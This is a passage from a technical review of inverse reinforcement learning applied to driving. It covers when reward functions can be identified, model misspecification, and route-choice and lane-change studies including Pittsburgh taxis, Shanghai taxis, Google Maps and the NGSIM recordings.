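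Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one an analyst can check. They stacked the equations, one for each state and action, that link the two drivers' unknown value functions. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S|-1$. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also derived a margin that the estimated matrix must exceed before an analyst can trust the result, because small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank.

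They also proved a negative result that applies to most driving. If the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather, no number of drivers is enough to identify the full reward. A driver may hate rain, but it falls whichever lane they choose, so a constant penalty for each rainy minute never affects their lane changes. This hardly matters for an automated car, but it matters a great deal to an economist estimating what people would pay to avoid driving in the rain.

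A short list of features can restore identifiability. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity changed independently of the firm's actions. With an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 required for identification. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it exactly. Similarly, a weighted sum of minutes and turns cannot include a special cost at one fork. But the assumed features then rule out rewards that the data could not, and if the list is wrong, the identified weights are wrong too.

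Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. They also analysed the more realistic case of choosing from a fixed list of environments, where picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. A driving simulator allows this kind of control, but on public roads analysts must mostly rely on whatever variation occurs.

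### Why the end of the trip matters

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that data from a single environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward. They studied maximum-entropy behaviour with deterministic outcomes, a single starting state and a known, fixed number of steps. Under these conditions, the data always determine the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant. Whether they also determine the reward of each action in each state depends on how the possible moves connect the states.

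In a city laid out like a chessboard, each block takes a car from a black junction to a white one or back. Adding 1 to the cost of every block that starts at a black junction and subtracting 1 from every block that starts at a white one doesn't change the total cost of a ten-block drive, because the drive includes five of each. But if cars can also wait at a junction, a ten-step drive may include six steps from black junctions and four from white ones, so the change affects behaviour. Kim and colleagues proved that, in networks where a car can get from any junction to any other, the individual rewards are identifiable over a long enough horizon exactly when the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor greater than one. This condition holds if cars can wait at even one junction, because waiting is a loop of length one.

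This result is consistent with the theorem that one policy leaves the value function free, because the two differ in how trips end. Kim and colleagues assume that every trip stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever the car is, and that the final position has no further value. Shaping then adds different amounts to trips that end in different places, which changes behaviour, so an analyst can rule it out. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes and to final positions with a known value.

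Driving data rarely satisfy that condition. Commuters stop when they reach their destinations, not after a set number of junctions. A five-second recording of a lane change has a fixed length, but the analyst doesn't know how much the driver values where the car is at the end. This unknown final value can absorb any potential, so the ambiguity returns.

### The economists' version

Economists have studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, in which people make a series of choices with future consequences. Choice probabilities determine only the differences in value between the actions available in a state. Without further restrictions, many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discount factors explain the same choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this negative result to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac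 and Thesmar (2002).

A standard remedy is to fix the discount factor and the transition probabilities and assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. That leaves as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, so the rewards have a unique solution. In a study of lane changes, for example, an analyst might set the reward for staying in lane to zero.

Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". In the slip-road example, suppose an analyst sets the cost of waiting to zero, along with the costs of what happens after pushing in. Drivers in the town try to push in 95% of the time, which then implies that pushing in has a cost of −3. The fitted driver therefore enjoys pushing in, while the true driver dislikes waiting and fears hard braking. Both cost functions fit the town data perfectly, and the fitted one predicts that the driver would still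 try to push in 95% of the time in the city.

In some industries, people always have an option whose reward is known, and the other rewards can be measured against it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which readers could always leave for a further reward of zero, which fixed the other rewards. A driver in the middle lane of a motorway has no comparable option.

### Scale against noise

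The doubled weights in the three-route example could mean stronger preferences or fewer mistakes. If a trajectory's probability is proportional to $e^{-C/\lambda}$, the data determine only $C/\lambda$. A driver with weights of 0.5 and 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$ behaves exactly like one with weights of 1.0 and 1.6 and $\lambda = 2$. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that $\lambda$ is known.

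Trajectories can determine the ratios between a driver's cost weights, but not how the overall size of those weights compares with another driver's. If a novice's fitted weights are half those of an experienced driver, the novice may care half as much about everything or may choose less consistently. A clearer satnav would help a novice who chooses inconsistently but do little for one who cares less.

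The randomness can also be explained without assuming that drivers make mistakes. In the economic models, each option has an extra reward that the driver sees and the analyst does not, such as shade on a hot day. The driver always picks the best option, but the choices look random to the analyst. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are the same as in the maximum-causal-entropy model.

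Fifteen drivers took route 3, which is worse than route 2 on both features. A navigation app that moved them to route 2 would help them if they chose route 3 by mistake, but would make them worse off if they had their own reasons for choosing it.

### How far ahead drivers look

A short-sighted driver who strongly dislikes delay can behave like a far-sighted driver who dislikes it less. Suppose overtaking a lorry has a cost of 2 in effort and risk. One driver looks four seconds ahead and assigns a cost of 0.5 to each second behind the lorry, while another looks ten seconds ahead and assigns 0.2. Staying behind has a total cost of 2 for both drivers, so both overtake half the time. If the lorry will leave the road in three seconds, the cost of staying behind falls to 1.5 for the first driver and 0.6 for the second, so the first overtakes 38% of the time and the second 20%.

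*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested how much this matters in a toy environment with two experts. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, one reward, unique up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With a fuller set of experts, a reward could fit only under the true discount factors, so variety among experts can help identify the horizon as well as the reward.

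Rolland and colleagues show that two drivers who differ only in their discount factors can also help to identify a shared reward, but the analyst has to know both factors. In practice, the analyst usually chooses the horizon. Huang and colleagues' five-second candidate trajectories, for example, leave out anything a driver was planning beyond five seconds. If a driver moves right early because of an exit half a kilometre ahead, a five-second model can represent this only as a preference for the right lane.

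### What drivers believe and what they get wrong

A driver who did not see a cyclist can produce the same trajectory as one who did not care. Suppose slowing down before a turn across a cycle lane costs 1, and cutting off a cyclist costs $K$. If the driver believes a cyclist is there with probability $q$, not slowing has an expected cost of $qK$. A driver with $q = 0.5$ and $K = 2$ slows half the time, and so does one with $q = 0.05$ and $K = 20$. If a bright light on the bicycle makes both drivers certain it is there, the first slows 73% of the time and the second almost always does. Better lights would change the second driver's behavior much more, but the original recordings could not have shown which kind of driver was common.

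Beliefs add many unknowns. With 100 states and three actions, a policy contains 200 independent probabilities. An unrestricted reward has 300 values, and beliefs about what follows each action add another 29,700. Analysts usually handle this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from what happened, but the assumption rules out the case of the unseen cyclist.

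Beliefs are easier to infer if the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on where professional tennis players choose to serve. Servers presumably want to win the game, so their choices reveal what they believe about their chances of winning with each serve, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. Driving has no comparable score, so separating a driver's beliefs from preferences would need other evidence, such as where the driver looked before turning.

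Preferences are even harder to infer from trajectories when drivers may make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) described behaviour as the output of a planner, the process that turns a reward into actions. Any behaviour fits any reward if the planner is strange enough. A driver who always tailgates may like being close to other cars and act on that preference competently, may hate being close and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or may have no preferences and tailgate out of habit.

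Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity cannot, in general, rule out the odd explanations, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair that fits. Analysts therefore need assumptions about how people err that they cannot get from behaviour alone. Some of these assumptions are more believable than others. For example, we have good reasons from outside the driving data to doubt that people systematically seek what they hate. But a claim that a driver misjudged a gap, rather than accepted the risk, also needs outside evidence.

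### When the assumed model of the driver is wrong

Every method needs a model of how costs lead to actions, and no model of human drivers will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in such a model are tolerable. It covers optimal behaviour, maximum causal entropy, and Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose actions by a softmax over the value of taking each action and then acting optimally.

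By one standard, an error in the inferred reward is harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Two rewards rank policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, a positive scale factor, and a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that preserves the average. For example, a 10% chance of a cost of 10 has the same effect as a certain cost of 1.

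Inverse reinforcement learning is robust to a wrong model of the driver only if the real driver always behaves as that model would under some reward equivalent to the driver's own. This result assumes unlimited data and a model that could have produced whatever the real driver does.

In the earlier examples, if the analyst gets the noise level wrong, the real driver behaves like the assumed one with rescaled weights. Rescaling preserves the ranking, so the analysis still holds. If the analyst assumes that everyone sees the cyclist, the driver with $K = 20$ appears to have $K = 1$. The inferred costs then make slowing and not slowing equally good, when the true costs strongly favour slowing. Assuming the wrong horizon for the lorry similarly changes the inferred weight of delay relative to overtaking.

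Requiring exactly the same ranking is a strict test, and an analyst may only need a reward that is nearly right. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, including when the observed policy differs slightly from the one the model predicts or when a model parameter is wrong.

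### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Many uses don't need a unique cost function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group the possible rewards by the data they would produce and, separately, by the result they would give in the intended use. Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result.

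Predicting the same drivers in the same setting always passes this test, because every reward that fits the policy reproduces it. Some changes to the setting pass too. Suppose the town imposes a fine for pushing in, worth 2 units of cost. All three drivers now push in 73% of the time, whether they fear braking, dislike pushing in, or, like the anchored driver, enjoy it. They still match because the fine adds the same known amount to each cost function and the shaping still cancels. But when they move to the city, where fewer cars yield, they behave differently from one another. Rawat and Rust cite general results showing that some predictions about a changed world are reliable even when the reward is not identifiable.

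Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for a recovered reward to transfer to a new environment. If observing a driver there would reveal nothing more about the reward, then any reward that fits the existing drivers also produces optimal behaviour there. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent off course. The reward was never identifiable because the wind blew independently of the agent's actions, but a reward recovered from experts under four wind patterns still gave the right policy under a new one. For merging, this suggests collecting data from places with different yielding habits, even if the exact costs cannot be identified.

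Explaining what drivers value is the least tolerant use, since the three slip-road drivers merge identically in the town for different reasons.

### Choosing among the costs that fit

A planner needs one decision even when many cost functions fit the trajectories. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they reach that decision. Some pick an arbitrary reward that fits, which often fails in new settings. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all the rewards that fit, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The paper's own method minimises the average loss across those rewards.

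A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. A planner can therefore use the centroid, or average, of the set of rewards that fit the trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli derived formulas for this centroid under three common models of behaviour.

Choosing what to average over is difficult. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 favours some policies before any data arrive. Suppose a driver can go directly to a destination or take a road to a fork and choose between two further roads. If all four roads have independent costs drawn uniformly from that range, going through the fork is best 64% of the time, because the driver can pick the cheaper of the two final roads. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make every policy equally likely.

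That removes one bias, but the answer still depends on the analyst's choices, even when the trips are the same. In the closed-route example, where every pair with $b = a + 0.30$ fits, a planner might have to choose between a 12-minute route with one hard left and a 14-minute route with none. Averaging evenly over values of $a$ from 0 to 1 gives $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.80$, so the planner takes the 12-minute route. Averaging from 0 to 0.5 gives $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.55$, so it takes the 14-minute route.

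Bayesian methods retain the whole range of plausible rewards by starting with a prior distribution over rewards and updating it with the demonstrations. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) used this uncertainty to train policies that hedge across the plausible rewards instead of optimizing for one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made Bayesian inference of rewards practical for larger problems, including a simulated highway and video games learned from raw pixels. Their network learns a distribution over the long-run value of each action. Those values can be converted into rewards in one step, whereas computing values from rewards would require solving the forward problem repeatedly.

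Their method can also choose the starting situation for the next demonstration to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible. In the closed-route example, a million more trips on routes 1 and 2 would leave the spread of $a$ along the line of fitting weights the same as in the prior. A few trips between places where minutes and turns don't trade off one for one would narrow it quickly. But the distribution covers only the uncertainty that the model includes. Bajgar and colleagues assume that experts are Boltzmann-rational, so if the drivers never saw the cyclist, further demonstrations could concentrate the distribution on the wrong cost.

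## Route-choice data from taxis and Google Maps

Studies of route choice have fitted cost functions to data ranging from 25 taxis' trips to 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps. Because the trips go to many destinations, they provide much of the variety needed to separate the weights on travel time, turns and road types.

### Twenty-five taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, they fitted the weights on a fifth of the remainder and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

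The cost function had 22 features, which were the miles of a route in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight on, left, right, hard left or hard right. Given only the origin and destination of a test trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.38% for the fastest route. The learned model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, and the fastest route did so on 43%. Expected travel time alone therefore predicted most of the distance these drivers covered, and the learned weights added about six percentage points.

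The learning method mattered less. Predicting with weights from the action-level model, which assigns probabilities one junction at a time, gave 77.74%. The methods differed more in the probabilities they assigned to test trips. The average log probability was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-level model, so maximum entropy typically gave the driver's exact route nearly three times the probability.

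Ziebart and colleagues expressed the costs in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds per mile. On that scale, the model added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length. Fifty extra segments therefore add 70 seconds to a route's cost, which penalises routes made of many short streets. The paper also plots the costs of turns and other road types in seconds, but doesn't print their values.

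These seconds can include delay as well as dislike, because the fastest-route baseline estimated travel time from each road's speed category and left out traffic lights and waits to turn. New segments often begin at junctions, so the 1.4 seconds may be mostly time lost there. A driver who cared only about arriving early would still appear to dislike turns and short streets in this model. To find out whether drivers dislike left turns apart from the delay, an analyst would need to include the time each turn takes as a feature and see what cost remains.

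### Adding traffic, time of day and individual roads

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a richer model, PROCAB, in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study of the same taxis. The model included reports of accidents, congestion and closures, collected every 15 minutes from Yahoo's traffic service. It had separate weights for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends, so it could learn that drivers avoid the interstate only at rush hour. In addition to these general weights, each road segment had its own cost to account for things the map didn't record. A penalty on large weights kept the model from memorising the training trips.

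PROCAB's predicted routes shared 82.6% of their distance with the real ones. The two studies used the same drivers, but they differed in several ways:

| | First study | PROCAB |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips used for training | 20% | 80% |
| Traffic and time of day | No | Yes |
| Separate cost for each segment | No | Yes |
| Distance match, fastest route | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Distance match, learned costs | 78.8% | 82.6% |
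| Trips with at least 90% matched | 53.0% | 61.0% |

Predicting that drivers would take the fastest route worked almost equally well in both studies, so PROCAB's test trips were probably no easier to predict. The extra four points therefore probably came from any or all of the larger training set, the context and the separate segment costs. Ziebart and colleagues didn't add these one at a time for route prediction, but they did test the effect of context on predicting a driver's next turn given the destination. PROCAB got 91.0% of turns right without context and 93.2% with it. A model that predicted each turn from the roads the driver had just used got 86.2% right, and random guessing got 46.4%.

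The same costs can be used to predict where a driver is going. If a taxi has driven several miles west, destinations to the east become unlikely, because few sensible routes to them begin that way. PROCAB computes how well the trip so far fits each possible destination and combines this with how often trips from that starting point end there. After a tenth of the trip, its best estimate was 6.7 km from the true destination on average, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, an earlier system that assumed drivers take efficient routes. The advantage mostly disappeared later in the trip, and with 60% of the route driven, Predestination was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 4.5 km compared with 4.7 km for PROCAB.

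All of these results come from one set of weights for all 25 drivers. That calls for some caution, because Ziebart and colleagues found in their own surveys that route preferences varied between people and situations. They asked 21 college students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as the morning rush hour, midnight and just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and only six students chose the same route in every situation. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred in any situation.

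The students also rated how they felt about exploring unfamiliar areas. Nine disliked it, eight liked it and four didn't care. A single weight fitted to such a group could be near zero, which would describe only the four who didn't care.

The taxi drivers rated how strongly different factors influenced their route choices, from one to five. Accidents scored highest at 4.50, followed by construction at 4.42, time of day at 4.31, sporting events at 4.27 and weather at 3.62. PROCAB had features for accidents, closures and time of day, but none for sporting events or weather. If drivers avoid the roads around a stadium on match days, the model can represent this only as a permanent cost on those roads or a cost at the times when matches usually take place.

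### The recursive logit and overlapping routes

Transport economists derived nearly the same model in a different way. In *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) described the recursive logit, in which a driver picks one road at a time based on the known cost of each option, the expected cost of the rest of the trip, and a random element that the analyst can't see. They showed that it is equivalent to a logit model over all possible routes, in which a route's probability falls exponentially with its cost. According to Tran and colleagues, it coincides with maximum-entropy IRL when the outcome of each turn is certain, future costs are not discounted, and the trip ends at its destination.

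The economists' version has a computational advantage. Each junction's $Z(s)$ is a weighted sum of the values at neighbouring junctions, so the equations are linear and a computer can solve them all at once instead of repeating the backward pass until the values stop changing.

Both models also have the weakness of treating overlapping routes as unrelated. Suppose three routes have equal costs, and two of them follow the same motorway but use different exits. Each route gets a third of the drivers. If one of the exits closes, a logit model divides the displaced drivers among the remaining routes in proportion to their existing shares, so half of all drivers end up on the motorway and half on the third route. Real drivers would mostly stay on the motorway and take the other exit, so the model would underestimate motorway traffic.

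One common correction, the path-size logit, lowers the probability of routes that share roads with others. Each route gets a factor $\kappa$ between zero and one, and its probability becomes proportional to $\kappa^\beta e^{-\text{cost}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. In the usual version, a road that two routes share counts half towards each. If the two motorway routes share 80% of their length, each has $\kappa = 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.2 = 0.6$, and the third has $\kappa = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities change from a third each to 27%, 27% and 45%.

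Path size requires a list of candidate routes, which the recursive logit was designed to avoid, so Fosgerau and colleagues proposed link size, a similar correction that adds up road by road. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger explained in the 2014 working paper that link size cannot properly represent how overlapping routes rise and fall in appeal together. Their 2015 paper, *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, lets the amount of randomness vary from road to road, which relaxes the rule that displaced drivers divide among the remaining routes in proportion to those routes' existing shares.

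In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) compared these models on Shanghai taxi trips from six days in April 2015, using a small network of 712 road segments. They kept 24,470 trips, all with a passenger on board and at least 15 segments long. They excluded shorter trips because about 80% of drivers on them took the shortest path and the models hardly differed.

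Their own model used adversarial IRL, in which a neural-network reward learns to distinguish real trips from generated ones while a policy learns to generate more realistic trips. It predicted routes better than the path-size logit and the recursive logit, and it still did so for destinations missing from the training data, even with only 100 training trips. Behaviour cloning needed 10,000 trips to do about as well on new destinations.

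The logit models performed poorly partly because of their inputs. Zhao and Liang gave the path-size logit five candidate routes for each pair of places, but in one example, 59 taxi trips between the same two places followed 12 different routes. The recursive logit gave each road the same cost for every destination, whereas the neural network's inputs included the remaining distance to the destination.

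Remaining distance was the most important input to the learned reward. Zhao and Liang explain that it guides the policy towards the destination during training, and that the model does much worse without such features. Its importance is therefore weak evidence of what drivers prefer. The network also rewarded main roads and penalised turns, especially left turns. But it had no data on travel times, so it could have learned both patterns from drivers who only wanted to arrive sooner.

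### Scaling up to Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) fitted costs to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, all from the same two weeks. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route, which was a stricter criterion than in the Pittsburgh study.

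At this scale, maximum-entropy IRL is slow because its backward pass has to spread outwards from each destination across the whole network. It can also fail outright: when costs get close to zero, the sum over looping routes becomes infinite. Barnes and colleagues' answer was Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which considers every possible route for the next $H$ steps and only the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

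1. Use the current costs to find the cheapest route to the destination from every segment. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, does this quickly.
2. Starting from those values, run the maximum-entropy backward pass $H$ times. This gives probabilities for the next $H$ turns that allow for many alternatives.
3. From each segment along the recorded trip, forecast which roads the model would use if it followed those probabilities for $H$ steps and then took the cheapest route.
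4. Make a second forecast that begins with the driver's real next turn and then continues as before.
5. Raise the costs of roads that appear more in the first forecast than in the second, and lower the costs of roads that appear less.

Three older methods are special cases of this model. With $H = 0$, the model compares the driver's route only with the lowest-cost route. This is equivalent to maximum margin planning if the costs include that method's margin. With $H = 1$, it becomes the action-level model, which Bayesian IRL uses. With no limit on $H$, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL.

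Barnes and colleagues found that $H = 10$ gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that drivers may plan the same way, by comparing many nearby options and approximating the rest. The evidence is weak, since with linear costs RHIP matched 45.5% of routes and the two probabilistic methods it was compared with each matched 45.2%.

"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" also divided the world into regions, each with its own cost function, and merged road segments that had only one way out. Training the global model still took 1.4 GPU-years.

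Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of driving trips exactly. Google's hand-tuned cost function, which added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.83%. The learned costs matched 49.58%, a relative improvement of about 16% over the hand-tuned function. Average overlap with the driver's route rose less, from 69% to 72%, so many of the new exact matches probably came from fixing short stretches of routes that were already nearly right.

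Comparing every method worldwide would have taken too much computation, so Barnes and colleagues did this in nine metropolitan areas. Here are the exact-match rates for driving, where the hand-tuned costs scored 42.7%:

| Form of the cost function | Maximum margin | Bayesian IRL | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
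| A correction for each segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network and segment corrections | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

RHIP's best score beat the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues describe these gains as statistically significant, but neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold. Their test was somewhat conservative because it did not account for all the methods being evaluated on the same trips. Even so, the practical reasons to choose RHIP over maximum entropy are speed and stability more than accuracy.

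The form of the cost function made a much bigger difference. Giving the neural network a separate correction for each road segment raised RHIP's accuracy by four points, just over half of its total gain over the hand-tuned costs. Those corrections account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. They can't help on roads without training data, and they don't explain why drivers use or avoid a particular road.

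Using the learned costs takes little computation. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that the system computes the cost of every segment once, stores the results and answers each request with an ordinary route search. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route. Barnes reports improvements for users in live A/B experiments, in which different users get different versions, but gives no figures. Tran and colleagues' August 2026 review still uses the project as its example of IRL at industrial scale.

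### What the learned costs contain

In Nottingham, Google's map marked one road as private property because it had a gate. The gate was almost never closed, and local drivers went through it, while Google Maps sent people on a long detour. The IRL model, trained on trips that included this road, learned a large bonus for the segment that cancelled the mistaken penalty. This improved the route, but the bonus corrects an error in the map and doesn't reflect a driver preference for gated roads.

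In Spokane, by contrast, the map wrongly showed a road as drivable when flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large penalty for that road. Tran and colleagues would treat such a blockage as part of the environment, like road connections and legal restrictions, rather than as a driver preference.

Barnes and colleagues chose their examples by looking for the largest segment corrections in each region. In these places, what looked like the strongest driver preferences were map errors, so the size of a correction doesn't show how much drivers care about a segment. Map errors may not account for most corrections, since smaller ones might reflect a pleasant view or an awkward junction.

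To test regional transfer, Barnes and colleagues trained models in five cities and tried each one in the other four. Accuracy fell by 2.5% on average compared with a locally trained model, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. But the model from Barcelona lost 9.1% in Syracuse, New York, while the model from Syracuse lost only 0.2% in Barcelona. Different preferences would more naturally cause losses in both directions. Barcelona's trips may have varied too little to determine some weights that matter in Syracuse, or the two maps may classify roads differently. The test can't distinguish these explanations from a difference in preferences.

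A more serious problem is that all the Google trips came from people using the app's navigation. Suppose drivers like two routes equally, and the app recommends the first. If half of them follow the app without thinking and the rest split evenly, 75% of trips will use the first route. A maximum-entropy model would then infer that the second route costs $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ more. If a minute of travel costs 0.5, that difference is equivalent to 2.2 minutes of travel, even though the drivers have no preference. An app that used the inferred costs would keep recommending the first route, and the next round of data would seem to confirm those costs.

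Many of the recorded drivers were following the existing system's suggestions, and neither of Google's publications estimates how much this affected the results. It probably made the improvement over the hand-tuned costs look smaller than it was, and it would have pulled the learned costs towards the old ones. The most informative trips are those where drivers ignored the app. Recording each suggestion would let analysts model its influence, and varying suggestions at random would be better still.

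The problem with the Pittsburgh taxi data was separating one trip from the next. Ziebart and colleagues split the GPS record into trips by looking for stops, but a taxi may stop no longer to let a passenger out than it would at a red light. When the method misses a drop-off, it joins two trips into one, and the first passenger's destination looks like a detour the driver chose.

Researchers have also used IRL to study where empty taxis look for passengers. In *DHPA*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) inferred the preferences of Shenzhen taxi drivers month by month. They compared 200 drivers whose hourly earnings had risen the most between July and December 2016 with 200 whose earnings had stayed about the same. For the drivers whose earnings rose, the weights on traffic and on the number of pickups in an area changed significantly over four to five months, but the weights on personal matters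 such as distance from home did not. None of the weights changed significantly for the drivers with steady earnings.

Pan and colleagues describe the change in drivers' behavior as drivers adjusting their preferences as they learn. But these drivers may have wanted to earn more per hour all along and only found out where the good fares were. The method assumes that each month's driving is close to the best the driver could do, so it has to treat any such learning as a change in preferences.

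## Cost weights fitted to recorded lane changes, merges and crossings

GPS traces record which roads a driver took, but not how closely the driver followed a lorry or how much room they left when merging. To fit a cost function to these choices, researchers need the positions of the car and every nearby vehicle, recorded several times a second.

### Recordings from rooftops and drones

Most of these recordings come from three public datasets. NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) uses video from cameras on buildings beside two Californian motorways, Interstate 80 near Emeryville and US Highway 101. It gives each vehicle's position ten times a second, and the US-101 site covers 640 metres of road with five main lanes. The highD dataset uses drone footage of six stretches of German motorway. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) gives its size as 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 km of driving. This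 averages only about 410 metres per vehicle, which takes 14 seconds to drive at 30 metres per second. INTERACTION uses footage from drones and fixed cameras in several countries, and concentrates on roundabouts, merges and junctions where drivers have to negotiate with each other.

These datasets contain many drivers but very little data on each one, so they are better for learning how driving varies between people than whether one person drives the same way from week to week.

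Small position errors produce large errors in acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), because both are calculated from differences between successive positions. Suppose each position has an independent error of about one centimetre. At ten frames a second, this produces typical errors of 2.4 m/s² in acceleration and 45 m/s³ in jerk, which would exceed the true values in most real driving. At five frames a second, the errors fall to about 0.6 m/s² and 6 m/s³.

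Huang and colleagues found the NGSIM positions very noisy and smoothed them with a filter that fits a cubic curve to each two-second window. Some smoothing is necessary, but it affects the fitted weights. If the cost depends on squared jerk, halving the recorded jerk roughly quadruples its weight, so a stronger filter can make the same drivers appear to care more about comfort.

### A typical cost function

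Most studies use features for speed, comfort, distance from other vehicles and progress towards a goal. Written as a cost, the function that Huang and colleagues fitted to the US-101 recordings is

$$C = \sum_t \Big[-w_1 v_t + w_2|a_t| + w_3|a^{\text{lat}}_t| + w_4|j_t| + w_5 e^{-h^{\text{front}}_t} + w_6 e^{-h^{\text{rear}}_t} + w_7 k_t + w_8 b_t\Big].$$

Here $v$ is speed, $a$ and $a^{\text{lat}}$ are forward and sideways acceleration, and $j$ is jerk. The headways $h$ are the gaps in seconds to the vehicles in front and behind, $k$ is one in a collision and zero otherwise, and $b$ is the total braking that the driver forces on the vehicles behind. The exponential penalizes short headways much more than long ones. Shortening a headway from three seconds to two adds 0.09 to the feature, while shortening it from two seconds to one adds 0.23.

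Other studies add lane position, usually as the distance from the lane the driver wants to be in. Time to collision is also common. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind and closing at 5 m/s is four seconds from a collision. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) use headway and the inverse of time to collision to sort driving into steady following, unsteady following and free driving, and they give each condition its own list of features.

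Huang and colleagues' cost function rewards speed itself, while Wu and colleagues' penalises the squared difference from the speed limit. Nobody can reach the limit in a rush-hour queue, so unless the other features account for the queue, the fitted weight will imply that drivers don't mind going slowly.

### Different settings, different weights

Naumann and colleagues (2020) studied the choice of features in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*, and compared costs across driving scenarios. Wu and colleagues' roundabout fits show how much the weights can vary with the scenario. With the weight on forward acceleration set to 1, the weight on jerk was 0.363 for cars driving freely and 0.007 for cars merging around another vehicle. The weight on speed fell much less, from 0.140 to 0.102.

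Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact. This is plausible, since a driver may accept a jolt to reach a gap. But the weights may also differ because the recordings came from two different roundabouts and the merging cost had two extra features for the distance between the cars. Each feature was also divided by its largest value in the data, so a single very jerky trajectory can raise the weight on jerk without any change in what drivers prefer.

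The merging weights transferred well to road layouts absent from the training data. Their average error rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres, while the error for free driving rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres. All of these errors are small partly because the method considers only trajectories with the same start and goal as the recorded one.

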